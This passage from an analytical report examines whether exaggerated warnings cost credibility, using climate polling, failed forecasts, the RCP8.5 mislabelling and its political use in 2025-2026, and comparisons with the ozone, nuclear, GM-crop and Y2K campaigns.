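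The recession does not explain everything, though. Gallup asked about eight environmental problems in March 2009, and global warming was the only one that significantly fewer people worried about than a year before. If money worries had crowded out the environment, concern about rivers and air should have dropped too. In a March 2009 post on the website Big Think titled *Gallup*, one writer blamed advocates and warned of a "dangerous communication trap". The writer argued that advocates kept presenting the science as the reason to act and illustrating it with hurricanes and other disasters, which opponents could easily attack as alarmism. The writer offered the poll figures as support, but they fit the other explanations as well.

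Party leaders probably influenced American concern about climate change more than scientists or the weather did. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of that concern from 2002 to 2010 and tested five possible influences on it. According to The Journalist's Resource, the two strongest effects came from Democratic statements in Congress, which raised concern, and Republican votes, which lowered it. Brulle and colleagues found that extreme weather had no effect on national opinion and that publicising scientific information had very little. They measured concern, not trust, and did not test whether exaggerated warnings influenced how politicians voted.

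Critics in the Australian press were accusing climate scientists of false prophecy as early as 1990, according to *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press* (Jaspal, Nerlich and van Vuuren, 2015). The self-taught sceptic John Daly had called them "False Prophets" in a book the year before, when hardly any climate forecast was old enough to have failed. Opponents therefore did not need a failed forecast to make the charge. But the accusation came after the alarming summer of 1988, so outspoken scientists may still have provoked their opponents, as Curry claims.

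### Seventy-nine forecasts of apocalypse

Many of the most dramatic climate forecasts have since failed. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, who study risk at Carnegie Mellon University, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The university describes their results in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, the predicted dates of 48 (61%) had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Forecasts made before 2000 put the disaster an average of 22 years away, and later ones 21 years.

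Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in fewer than half of theirs. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, counted search results and found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online. They suggest that the media are biased against uncertainty, not against science. But famous forecasters such as Prince Charles would attract attention however they spoke, so part of the gap in visibility may come from who was speaking.

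Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of failed forecasts can undermine trust in the underlying science, but this is an inference. They measured how visible the forecasts were, and for the effect on trust they relied on the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Fischbeck described the effect as a possibility, saying that after many failures "I may be unwilling to take future forecasts seriously".

A collection like theirs can't include a correct forecast of the end of the world, because no one would survive to record it. Forty-eight cases in which the world didn't end therefore count heavily against Paul Ehrlich, who spoke of "near certainty", but much less against someone who gave a small probability. Some of the 79 were closer to deadlines than forecasts. Prince Charles said in 2009 that the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour before it risked catastrophic climate change.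 That period ended in 2017, but he had never said that a collapse would come that year. He did damage his case by setting new dates when the old ones expired.

Defenders of climate science reply that its formal warnings have a much better record than those of its celebrities. In *Climate and nature emergency*, Cottey (2022) reviewed scientists' open letters to humanity, starting with one from the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1992, and maintained that none had been a false alarm. When scientists issued a second notice in 2017, they plotted nine measures of environmental stress since 1960. All had worsened except the release of ozone-destroying chemicals, which governments had acted to stop.

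Cottey's essay makes an argument but does not test it. The 1992 letter was hard to prove wrong because its warning that "no more than one or a few decades remain" to avert the threats could mean any date from 2002 to the 2020s or later. Worsening pressure on the environment does not confirm the human disasters that the letter warned of.

Predictions of temperature are easier to check, and most have held up. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed, and found 14 consistent with it after accounting for the actual rise in greenhouse gases and other influences. This supports Fischbeck's view that forecasts usually go wrong in the step from predicting the climate to predicting what it will do to people. Forecasters can also overstate the risk by assuming emissions that are too high, as with the high-emissions scenario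 RCP8.5, and that mistake is harder to spot because there is no set date by which the forecast can be proved wrong.

### Fear, hope and "crisis" in experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of an alarming message from the effects of recessions and elections. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern?*, showed 882 Americans a blog post by an invented climate scientist, Professor Wilson. They randomly varied whether he sounded pessimistic ("I am extremely scared"), optimistic or neutral. He also either told a story about a heatwave that closed his children's school or gave statistics about heatwaves.

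Readers rated Wilson's credibility at 5.01 on a seven-point scale when the post was pessimistic, 5.02 when it was optimistic and 4.86 when it was neutral. The differences were about an eighth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. A rough calculation from these figures rules out a loss from pessimism of more than about 0.05 points. Readers found the pessimistic post more emotionally intense than the neutral one (4.55 against 3.87), but they were no more worried about the climate and no more willing to act.

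Tone mattered more when it suited the content. Wilson's credibility was highest when he told the family story with optimism, at 5.18, compared with 4.70 when he told it without feeling. That gap, about 0.4 of a standard deviation, was the largest effect on credibility in the experiment.

However, Wilson never claimed more than the evidence supported, and his readers judged him within minutes. The experiment therefore tested the effect of an alarming tone rather than of exaggeration. The online game in which British players paid for protection against extreme seasons came closer to testing exaggeration, and even heavy exaggeration reduced their response to an accurate warning by only about 8%.

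Calling climate change a "crisis" seems to make little difference to how people respond. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested the message that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change, with and without the statement that 88% agree it constitutes a crisis. Without that statement, the message corrected people's estimates of the consensus by almost half a standard deviation and raised their belief in climate change and their worry about it by a tenth of a standard deviation or less. The message was about as effective with the statement included.

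Alarming messages can increase some climate actions and reduce others. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy account of the consequences of climate change increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other message. But it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that got real trees planted. A campaign that measured only shares would rate this message as its most effective and miss the drop in effort.

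### "Twelve years"

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 to have a good chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. The *Guardian* wrote that the world had 12 years to limit a climate change catastrophe. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change. She later mocked people who took this literally.

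Myles Allen, an Oxford climate scientist who had helped write the IPCC report, asked protesters that spring to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. The IPCC had calculated when emissions must fall to meet a target, and missing that date does not cause an abrupt change in the climate. The IPCC's central estimate is that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 degrees. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so each year of delay at that rate adds about 0.02 degrees (0.45 × 0.04). Some of these increases could do more harm than others, for example by destabilising an ice sheet, but nobody can say that one of the more harmful ones will come in 2030.

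Deadlines are useful when they apply to an action. The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol set dates for ending CFC production, so companies knew when to stop. A date for cutting emissions can work in the same way. Campaigners overstate the risk when they present that date as the date of the disaster, and the public will then see an uneventful 2031 much as it saw the uneventful New Year of 2000 after the Y2K warnings. The British online magazine spiked (2024) has already mocked scientists and activists for a window that is "always just about to close shut".

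So far, polls do not show that alarming climate messages lost the public. Use of the phrase "climate emergency" in the media rose more than a hundredfold in 2019, the year after the IPCC report. In March 2019, 42% of Americans told Gallup that the news underestimated global warming, a record at the time, and in 2020 a record 46% worried about it a great deal. The share who said the news exaggerated global warming was 33% to 34% from 2016 to 2018 and 37% in 2024. The more alarming messages could have caused that small rise, but it had disappeared by 2026.

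Trust in scientists in general also looks high. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that most people in most countries trusted scientists and wanted them to take a larger part in policymaking. The survey measured trust in scientists as a whole at a single point in time, so it can't show whether trust in climate scientists has fallen.

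The deadline in the 12-year claim has not yet passed. Emissions are still far above the IPCC's 2030 target of 45% below their 2010 level, so the world will almost certainly miss it. The world will also almost certainly not end in 2030. If campaigners who blurred the difference between missing the target and the world ending lose trust as a result, the loss should show first among independents, whose answers to Gallup have moved in both directions before.

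## What did it cost to present a worst-case climate scenario as the expected future?

Presenting the climate scenario RCP8.5 as the expected future gave opponents of climate policy a complaint that most climate scientists had to accept as fair. President Trump used the complaint in a 2025 executive order, and his officials then used it to oppose worst-case planning in general. The administration would have cut climate policy anyway, and the effect on public trust is still unknown.

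### What an emissions scenario is

An emissions scenario is a set of assumptions about future population, economic growth, energy and land use, from which researchers calculate how much greenhouse gas people would emit. Climate modelling groups run the same few scenarios so they can compare results. Each scenario describes what would follow from its assumptions and is not a prediction that they will come true.

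RCP8.5 was the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" that scientists developed around 2010. The number is the radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy the Earth takes in because of human emissions, measured in watts per square metre. The other three reach 2.6, 4.5 and 6.0.

RCP8.5 described a world with no climate policy, a large population and about five times as much coal use by 2100. Its developers wanted its forcing to be higher than in about 90% of the no-policy scenarios then in print. According to Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, they used the literature as it stood in September 2007. That percentage is not a probability, since researchers write scenarios for many purposes, but Detlef van Vuuren, a leading designer of these scenarios, describes RCP8.5 as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

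RCP8.5 looked less extreme when it appeared in 2011. Global emissions had risen 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario* that emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Growth then flattened, and for the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5.

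### How the worst case became "business as usual"

Some researchers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing. Van Vuuren considers this incorrect, but the way officials presented the scenarios made it an easy mistake. USGCRP's *U.S. Global Change Research Program General Decisions Regarding Climate-Related Scenarios* (2015), a planning document for the Fourth National Climate Assessment, the climate report that US law requires every four years, describes RCP8.5 as continued high growth in emissions and the other three pathways as mitigation. For studies of the effects on people and nature, federal officials chose RCP8.5 as the high case and RCP4.5 as the low one.

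The assessment used one high and one low pathway for practical reasons. The two resembled the pair in the previous assessment, and having a high and a low case would make the findings easier to communicate. But anyone who sees only these two will probably take the high one for a world without climate policy and the gap between them for the benefit of acting, even though most published no-policy futures lay between the two.

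In July 2017 David Wallace-Wells wrote in *New York* magazine that the IPCC's median projection was about four degrees of warming by the end of the century if the world stayed on its present course. That was the median for RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario, but he presented it as the median for all scenarios.

In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so they can be compared in degrees of warming. The ranges in the table cover the middle 90% of the model's results.

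| Scenario | Year | Assumption about policy | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | No climate policy | 4.9 (3.7 to 6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5, its successor | 2017 | No climate policy | 4.6 (3.5 to 6.2) |
| New "high" | 2026 | Governments roll back current policies | 3.3 (2.6 to 4.4) |
| New "medium" | 2026 | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9 (2.2 to 3.9) |

People who took SSP5-8.5 for the expected future were expecting 1.7 degrees more warming than current policies would bring. Hausfather estimates that about 0.7 degrees of this gap comes from progress in cutting emissions and the other degree or so from treating an unlikely scenario as the normal one. If he is right, the larger part was an overstatement even by the evidence of the time. His split is a rough judgement, and he has a stake in the subject because he worked on the national assessment that the administration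 later attacked.

### The dispute among scientists

Scientists were the first to object. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the scenario's fivefold growth in coal was "exceptionally unlikely". In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked colleagues to stop calling the scenario business as usual and suggested three lower ones as more plausible. By 2025 Hausfather thought the highest of those three was also unlikely.

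Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied in 2020 that RCP8.5 was still the closest match to the total carbon dioxide emitted since 2005. That match was weak support for using RCP8.5 to describe 2100, because the four pathways differ little in their first decades and critics were objecting to the coal that RCP8.5 adds later.

Studying high-end scenarios while admitting that they are unlikely is easier to defend. Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, points out that scientists often want to know what happens at a given level of warming, such as four degrees, however the world gets there. Some models warm slowly and reach four degrees this century only with very high emissions. Without those runs, scientists would have fewer models for studying a four-degree world.

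Warming could still pass four degrees. Hausfather finds a one-in-four chance of this by 2150 under the new medium scenario. Thawing permafrost and dying forests could also release carbon that many models leave out, so moderate human emissions could produce more forcing than the scenario's name implies.

Kopp also objects to the idea that an unlikely outcome has no place in policy, since engineers and emergency planners routinely prepare for events they don't expect. He cites probabilistic projections that give a 0.5% chance of forcing above 8.5 in 2100, with a median of 5.1. Suppose that a higher sea wall would prevent $10 billion of damage, but only in a world above 8.5. At 0.5%, the extra height is worth up to $50 million. A planner who had read that this world was as likely as not would spend up to $5 billion. The worst case belongs in the calculation at either probability, but treating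 it as being as likely as not gives it a hundred times too much weight.

### From the journals to an executive order

Conservatives turned the scientists' objection into a policy demand. Project 2025, the plan for a second Trump term that the Heritage Foundation published in 2023, criticized a return to "fear-based rhetoric" at the Environmental Protection Agency. It proposed that the agency stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including those derived from RCP8.5, on the new administration's first day.

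On 23 May 2025 Trump signed an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science" (Federal Register, 2025), which listed the use of RCP8.5 among examples of misleading government science. He objected that the scenario assumed more coal use than estimates of recoverable reserves would allow, and that scientists themselves had warned against presenting it as likely. Scientists had in fact given that warning, so nobody could answer the criticism by defending the presentation of RCP8.5 as likely. In a fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), White House officials went further and blamed the scenario for policies that hamper the American energy industry.

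The order's description of RCP8.5 was also flawed. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who had criticised the use of the scenario for years, thought the description fell short of the gold standard, perhaps far short (Pielke 2025, *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?*).

In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by five sceptical scientists, including Judith Curry, who had earlier reprinted Schneider's last exchange about worst cases. The EPA was then proposing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. Its proposal cited the report more than two dozen times, according to The Japan Times (2025). In Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025), the climate scientist Andrew Dessler explains why he and dozens of colleagues published a rebuttal. RCP8.5 was one of the few subjects on which the two sides broadly agreed,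 though Dessler and his colleagues accused the department of framing even that misleadingly.

Hausfather had spent years correcting descriptions of RCP8.5 as the expected future, and the government used his work against climate policy. In Skeptical Science's *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research*, he still maintained that scientists should describe the scenario as an unlikely worst case.

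The Union of Concerned Scientists has since published a draft plan, apparently by the Energy Department's authors, to replace the national assessment. *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment* argues that the 2023 assessment violates Trump's order, and uses RCP8.5 as its leading example of exaggeration. It quotes the assessment's forecast that mass fish deaths in northern lakes will double by mid-century in a "very high scenario", with no figure for any other scenario. One reviewer commented in the margin that the assessment mentions the highest scenarios more often than all the others combined.

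Their proposed remedy went well beyond RCP8.5 and would have limited the next assessment to futures with no more than three degrees of warming. The middle estimate under current policies is already 2.9 degrees, so this rule would have excluded nearly half of the outcomes that Hausfather's model gives for those policies. Another margin comment raised part of the problem, that warming depends on the climate's sensitivity as well as on emissions.

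### The retirement and the president's post

In April 2026 van Vuuren and colleagues published the seven scenarios that modellers will use for the next round of IPCC reports. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Chris Smith, one of the team, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had not been implausible in 2010 but that people's actions had since made it so.

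On 16 May Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on his social media site and claimed that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted that its own projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" That committee, the IPCC, had published no such admission and doesn't write the scenarios. The *New York Post* reported that the panel had "quietly adjusted" its scenarios, although their designers had been meeting since 2023 and had put their proposal up for public review. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) reported that some people on the right took the change to mean that global warming was no significant threat.

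Scientists could not easily answer in detail because the designers had embargoed the underlying data until 1 September, even for social media posts. Hausfather's comparison in degrees therefore came out more than three months after Trump's post. By then, the public had heard the simple claim that a forecast had failed, and the more accurate account, which involved both progress and mislabelling, was harder to explain.

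Trump also did not mention that the scientists had used the same plausibility test to eliminate the best outcomes as well as the worst. The new scenarios no longer include any in which warming stays below 1.5 degrees. In the most hopeful one, warming peaks at about 1.8 degrees around mid-century and falls to 1.6 by 2100. That decline depends on removing 655 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150, about sixteen years of emissions at today's rate.

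### The proposal to amend the assessment

On 25 August 2026 the US Global Change Research Program, which produces the national assessments, proposed an amendment to the 2023 edition. The program's new director, Matthew Wielicki, was a former geochemist who had called climate change an "imaginary problem", according to Eos. *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (Frazin, 2026) quotes the amendment's central instruction, which would bar agencies from calling such high-emission futures "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant".

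The first five terms restate what scientists had been asking for since 2017. Wielicki's explanation was also close to theirs. In *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy*, an article for the conservative website The Daily Wire, Olohan quotes him as saying that stress tests for climate models had somehow become "the business as usual idea". Only the last term, "policy-relevant", would stop an agency from using the scenario as a stress test.

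Kopp opened his formal comment by asking the programme to withdraw the whole amendment, though he agreed that RCP8.5 is not a central scenario. He pointed out that the 2023 assessment already calls RCP8.5 "very high" and RCP4.5 "intermediate", so the officials had corrected the 2015 labels before the administration attacked them. But accurate labels don't resolve the complaint about the fish, because a reader who sees only the "very high" figure still can't tell what to expect. By that standard, parts of the 2023 assessment were simplified warnings, though not overstatements.

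Besides RCP8.5 and its successor, the amendment targets SRES A2, an older scenario that assumes lower concentrations of carbon dioxide than RCP8.5, according to Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026). *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) notes that the amendment has no matching caution about the most optimistic scenario. Yet the projections Kopp cites give only a 1% chance of forcing below 2.6 in 2100, and the assessment's lowest scenario reaches 1.9. Kopp concludes that this scenario is even less likely than the highest one.

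The public had fifteen days to comment. California and other states objected that the change would be "arbitrary and capricious", the legal ground on which American courts can overturn an agency's decision. California's lawyers also complained that the amendment appeared not to have been peer-reviewed and looked partly AI-written (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists*, 2026). The programme does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

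### How much did the mislabelling matter?

The order of events suggests that the administration did not need RCP8.5 as a motive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* dates the reported cancellation of the programme's main contract to April 2025, a month before the executive order. Also in April, the administration stopped work on the next assessment and dismissed its staff. In July it took the programme's website offline, along with all the earlier assessments.

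The EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding fits the same pattern. In a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Pielke noted that RCP8.5 did not exist when the agency made the finding in 2009, so the scenario can't have distorted it. The agency published the final repeal in February 2026, two months before van Vuuren and colleagues retired the high scenarios. One of the agency's arguments for the repeal was that limits on vehicle emissions would achieve too little to be worthwhile.

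The officials had other complaints, which would have remained even if everyone had described RCP8.5 correctly. The draft plan to replace the assessment accuses it of ignoring the benefits of carbon dioxide, misusing statistics on disaster costs and choosing biased authors.

The mislabelling gave the Trump administration an argument that opponents found hard to contest. American agencies have to justify a change of course well enough to satisfy a court, and specialists immediately contradicted most of the administration's claims about climate science. On RCP8.5, they agreed with the basic criticism but disputed the conclusions the administration drew from it. An agency that drops high-end projections can now cite Trump's order, the 2026 paper and scientists' own warnings since 2017. Whether a court would accept this justification for a rule with large consequences is untested.

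This is a stronger example of lost credibility than the shortened Schneider quotation, because here the officials could quote scientists accurately. But the damage is to the argument, and the effect on policy may be small because the administration had already dismantled the programme that wrote the assessments. If the amendment takes effect, it will mainly harm planners who used RCP8.5 properly, to test what a sea wall or a power grid could withstand.

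Any loss of public trust has yet to show. Gallup last asked Americans whether the news exaggerates global warming in March 2026, a month before the new scenarios appeared, and is due to ask again in March 2027. An effect would again be easiest to see among independents, if many of them heard about the retirement.

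## Why did some campaigns pay for overstatement and others not?

The five campaigns' effects on policy depended more on how much sacrifice it took to heed the warning than on how accurate the warning was. Changes in public trust are harder to explain because only the climate campaign has a long series of polls that use the same question.

| Campaign | How people simplified or overstated the warning | Was the danger real? | Did action avert it? | Measured change in trust | Policy result |
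|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Death tolls far above standard estimates, and no comparison with coal | Yes, but much smaller than the boldest claims | Partly, since serious accidents still happened | No change that polls can link to the claims | Phase-outs, which several governments have reversed or reconsidered since 2022 |
| Ozone | Single figures for uncertain losses, and a warning in 1992 of an Arctic hole | Yes | Mostly, with full recovery decades away | Nobody measured it | A worldwide phase-out of CFCs |
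| Climate | Deadlines presented as dates of disaster, and the worst case as the expected one | Yes | No | Share of Americans who say the news exaggerates, 1997 to 2026: Republicans 34% to 71%, Democrats 23% to 3%, all adults 31% to 32% | Treaties and targets, with emissions still far above them |
| Modified crops | Weak rat studies, and a false link to farmer suicides | Not for health, as far as scientists can tell, but yes for weeds and milkweed | No, where it was real | No measurement from before and after the claims failed | Almost no cultivation in the European Union, and labelling laws |
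| Y2K | Predictions of collapse, and advice to check everything | Yes for critical systems, hardly at all for most others | Yes | Favourable view of the repairs: 63% in 2000, 14% in 2024 (different questions) | Hundreds of billions of dollars spent on repairs |

People overstated the danger in all five campaigns, so overstatement alone can't explain why the results differed. The strength of the evidence doesn't explain the difference either. Quiggin points out that decades of climate research have failed to move governments to vigorous action. Y2K work was funded, although Quiggin notes that almost no peer-reviewed research ever assessed how serious the problem was or how best to respond.

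### What it cost to act on ozone and climate

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has the best-known explanation of why the ozone treaty succeeded and the first climate treaty did not. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) starts with how similar the two problems look. Both come from long-lived gases that mix around the world, and no country can solve either alone. Yet the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously under a Republican president, while in 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from cuts.

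He argues that the United States followed its own interest both times. The ozone figures below come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the climate figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Expected effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
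| Benefits if the United States acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |

The table also shows how much each warning could be exaggerated without undermining the case for action. The EPA's estimate of benefits rested on a projection of more than five million skin-cancer deaths by 2165, which was as uncertain as the earlier cancer estimates. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, the true figure would have been about $36 billion, well above the cost. An American senator could therefore doubt most of what ozone scientists said and still vote for the treaty. Kyoto would have broken even only if Nordhaus and Boyer had understated its benefits 27-fold.

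Y2K resembled ozone in this respect. A bank that repaired its programs protected itself whatever its rivals did, and usually at modest cost.

Consumers could also act on ozone with little sacrifice. Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before the government banned CFC propellants, and giving up spray deodorant was much easier than giving up home heating.

Sunstein says the estimates shaped how officials saw the choice, but he doesn't vouch for them. The climate figures were especially open to dispute. Kyoto's benefits looked tiny because the agreement bound only industrialised countries, and Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by 0.03 degrees by 2100. Anyone who saw the agreement as a first step toward broader action would have counted more benefits.

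Others think he has the history wrong. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, argues that officials at the EPA, NASA and the State Department pushed the ozone treaty through despite White House resistance. American manufacturers, already subject to the spray-can ban, wanted their European competitors under the same rules. Both men draw on a book by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Benedick describes the White House's resistance at length, but he also says a major break came with a study in which the president's economic advisers found that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

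Magraw (2008), a government official at the time, argues in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* that cost-benefit analysis had little influence on Kyoto. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation and a Senate that refused to approve almost any environmental treaty. When a staff member asked President George W. Bush in 2001 why he would not sign, Bush apparently answered that it wouldn't be cool.

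These objections weaken the claim that a calculation decided either treaty, but they barely affect the simpler claim that the ozone problem was cheap to fix. Grundmann himself says that substitutes quickly became available. He adds in *Ozone and climate governance* that five companies in four countries made most of the world's CFCs, whereas greenhouse gases come from energy, housing, farming and transport everywhere, a difference senators could see without a study.

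Europe's behaviour is better evidence than America's that self-interest affected whether governments treated scientific warnings as alarmism or sound advice. In 1985 American officials promoted a theory that ozone might suddenly collapse, and European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering". Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFCs, and its government listened closely to the manufacturer ICI. By 1990 the Europeans wanted a complete phase-out, and ICI had realised that it could sell the substitutes. On climate the two sides swapped places, with Europe pressing for cuts and the United States preferring to wait. Cheaper substitutes don't fully explain why Europe changed its position on CFCs, though, because the evidence that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole arrived in the same years.

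Climate change also differs from ozone loss in that the people who would pay to prevent it are often not those who would benefit most. In the projections Sunstein used, 2.5 degrees of warming would cost India 4.9% of its national income, the United States 0.45% and China 0.22%. In contrast, rich countries with many fair-skinned people were most at risk from ozone loss, and they could pay poorer countries not to build CFC plants. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that the likely victims of climate change are too poor to pay the emitters. Making emissions cuts cheaper would not solve this problem. Orszag and Dinan (2008), economists at the Congressional Budget Office, thought a worldwide carbon price would lower the total cost but was much less likely to change who benefits.

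Costs alone don't explain US climate policy since then. By 2012 Sunstein was arguing that the benefits of a sensible climate agreement would greatly outweigh its costs (*Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?*, Physics Today, 2012), and solar power has become far cheaper. The United States nevertheless left the Paris climate agreement under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Party division explains the later reversals better than changing costs do, although it can't explain the unanimous 1997 Senate vote.

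The weak results of climate policy are therefore poor evidence that alarming messages made the campaign lose its credibility, because governments had a strong reason to hold back even if they fully believed the warnings.

### Why Y2K became a hoax and ozone mostly didn't

Some people do call the ozone hole a hoax. Haag (2023), in *No, the hole in the ozone layer has not repaired itself*, checked social media posts that described it as a manufactured emergency. The University of Sheffield's *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"* describes British commenters who cite ozone and acid rain as earlier scares like climate change. Lieberman (1998), in *Doomsday Déjà Vu*, had already used the ozone warnings to argue against the Kyoto agreement within a year of its signing.

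The good news that the 2025 ozone hole was small prompted a writer for the conservative website Townhall (2025) to recall her kindergarten teachers' warnings from 1988. They had said that the hole would grow, the world would boil, acid rain would burn the crops and smog would make cities uninhabitable. She contrasted these warnings with the snow outside her window. Only the warning about the hole came from the ozone campaign. The others came from other campaigns, or from a teacher who had muddled them, so ozone scientists lost credibility with her for forecasts they never made.

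These are scattered remarks, whereas most Americans in the YouGov poll called Y2K exaggerated. Nobody seems to have polled the public the same way about ozone, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but it is probably real. Three differences between the cases help to explain it.

Instruments recorded the ozone damage before governments acted and still record it, and anyone can look up the readings from Halley Station. Y2K left much less evidence. The journalist Farhad Manjoo told WNYC Studios that after averting a disaster "you have no record that it was an actual problem", which is nearly true of Y2K.

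Y2K also seemed to have a control group, because Russia, South Korea and thousands of small businesses did little to prepare and had few problems. Just before the new year, 70% of Americans had told Gallup that major problems were likely abroad. The Conversation argues that software patches protected those who hadn't prepared, but that is much harder to get across than "Italy was fine". CFCs allowed no such comparison, because the gases mix worldwide and a country that refused to cut them would still have shared in the recovery.

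Finally, ozone scientists are still around to explain what happened, whereas the official Y2K bodies soon closed. Australia's Senate reviewed the country's whole repair programme in five pages, according to Quiggin.

### Why bans outlasted the claims behind them

The campaigns against nuclear technology and genetically modified crops both lost arguments with scientists, but the laws they had won lasted for years. This was because the campaigns' supporters had other reasons to object, and a ban stays in place until somebody repeals it.

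The cases of nuclear power and modified crops diverged when the consequences of caution became more serious. The gas shortage of 2022 made European governments reconsider nuclear power, but European shoppers have faced no such shock over modified crops, because their farmers can still import modified feed. Kenya did face one, and in October 2022, during its worst drought in forty years, it lifted the ban that Séralini's study had prompted.

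If this is right, a crop disease that only a genetically modified variety could resist would change European law faster than another feeding study would. Anti-nuclear campaigners would probably have lost much of their support after 2022 even if their death tolls had been accurate.

### Other explanations

Five other features of the campaigns might explain who paid for overstatement.

| | Nuclear power | Ozone | Climate | Modified crops | Y2K |
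|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date for checking the claim | No | Only for the Arctic warning of 1992 | For some forecasts | No | Yes |
| Who made the boldest claims | Campaigners and a few scientists | Scientists, journalists and politicians | Campaigners, politicians and some scientists | Campaigners and a few scientists | Consultants and popular writers |
| Organised opposition | Industry | Industry, until about 1988 | Industry and, in the United States, one party | Industry | Only a few sceptics |
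| Regular reviews that could revise the claims | No | Yes, tied to required cuts | Yes, but with weaker obligations | No | No |
| A danger people can still see | After accidents | Yes | Yes | Not for health | No |

A failed prediction is easier to notice when it has a date. Neither Y2K nor genetically modified food caused the disaster that the most vocal campaigners predicted, but only Y2K became a joke, perhaps because there was no particular day on which people could notice that modified food had not made them ill. Carl Sagan's forecast for the Kuwaiti oil fires failed just as visibly as the Y2K predictions. NASA's warning of an Arctic ozone hole did too, yet governments tightened the ozone treaty a few months later.

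Overstatement seems to damage scientists' personal reputations more than campaigners'. Sternglass and Séralini lost their standing among other scientists, whose opinion mattered to their work, while Greenpeace's supporters did not judge it by what reviewers thought of its claims. Quick correction may limit the damage. NASA's scientists announced within three months that no Arctic ozone hole had formed, and the IPCC withdrew its claim about Himalayan glaciers soon after it became news. Neither seems to have suffered much, although these are only two examples.

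As an explanation, organised opposition fits the climate case best, since Republican voters turned sceptical after their politicians and commentators did. Y2K had no organised opponents and was ridiculed the most, so opposition cannot be necessary for ridicule. Critics of the ozone campaign lost their strongest backers when DuPont and other producers decided they could accept a phase-out.

Regular review does not seem enough to explain the ozone campaign's advantage. In WMO's chronology, four of the five rounds of changes to the ozone treaty between 1990 and 1999 came the year after a full scientific assessment. But the IPCC has also revised its reports regularly since 1990, and Republicans' trust still fell. When scientists retired the highest emissions scenarios in 2026, Trump called it an admission of error. Revision also did little for the ozone warnings until governments had agreed to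 act on them. In 1982 some American delegates admitted that they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then.

Whether people can still see the danger distinguishes ozone from Y2K, but it does not explain other cases. Republicans have grown more sceptical about climate change even as the planet has kept warming, and many people distrust genetically modified food without any visible harm from it.

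### Five cases are too few

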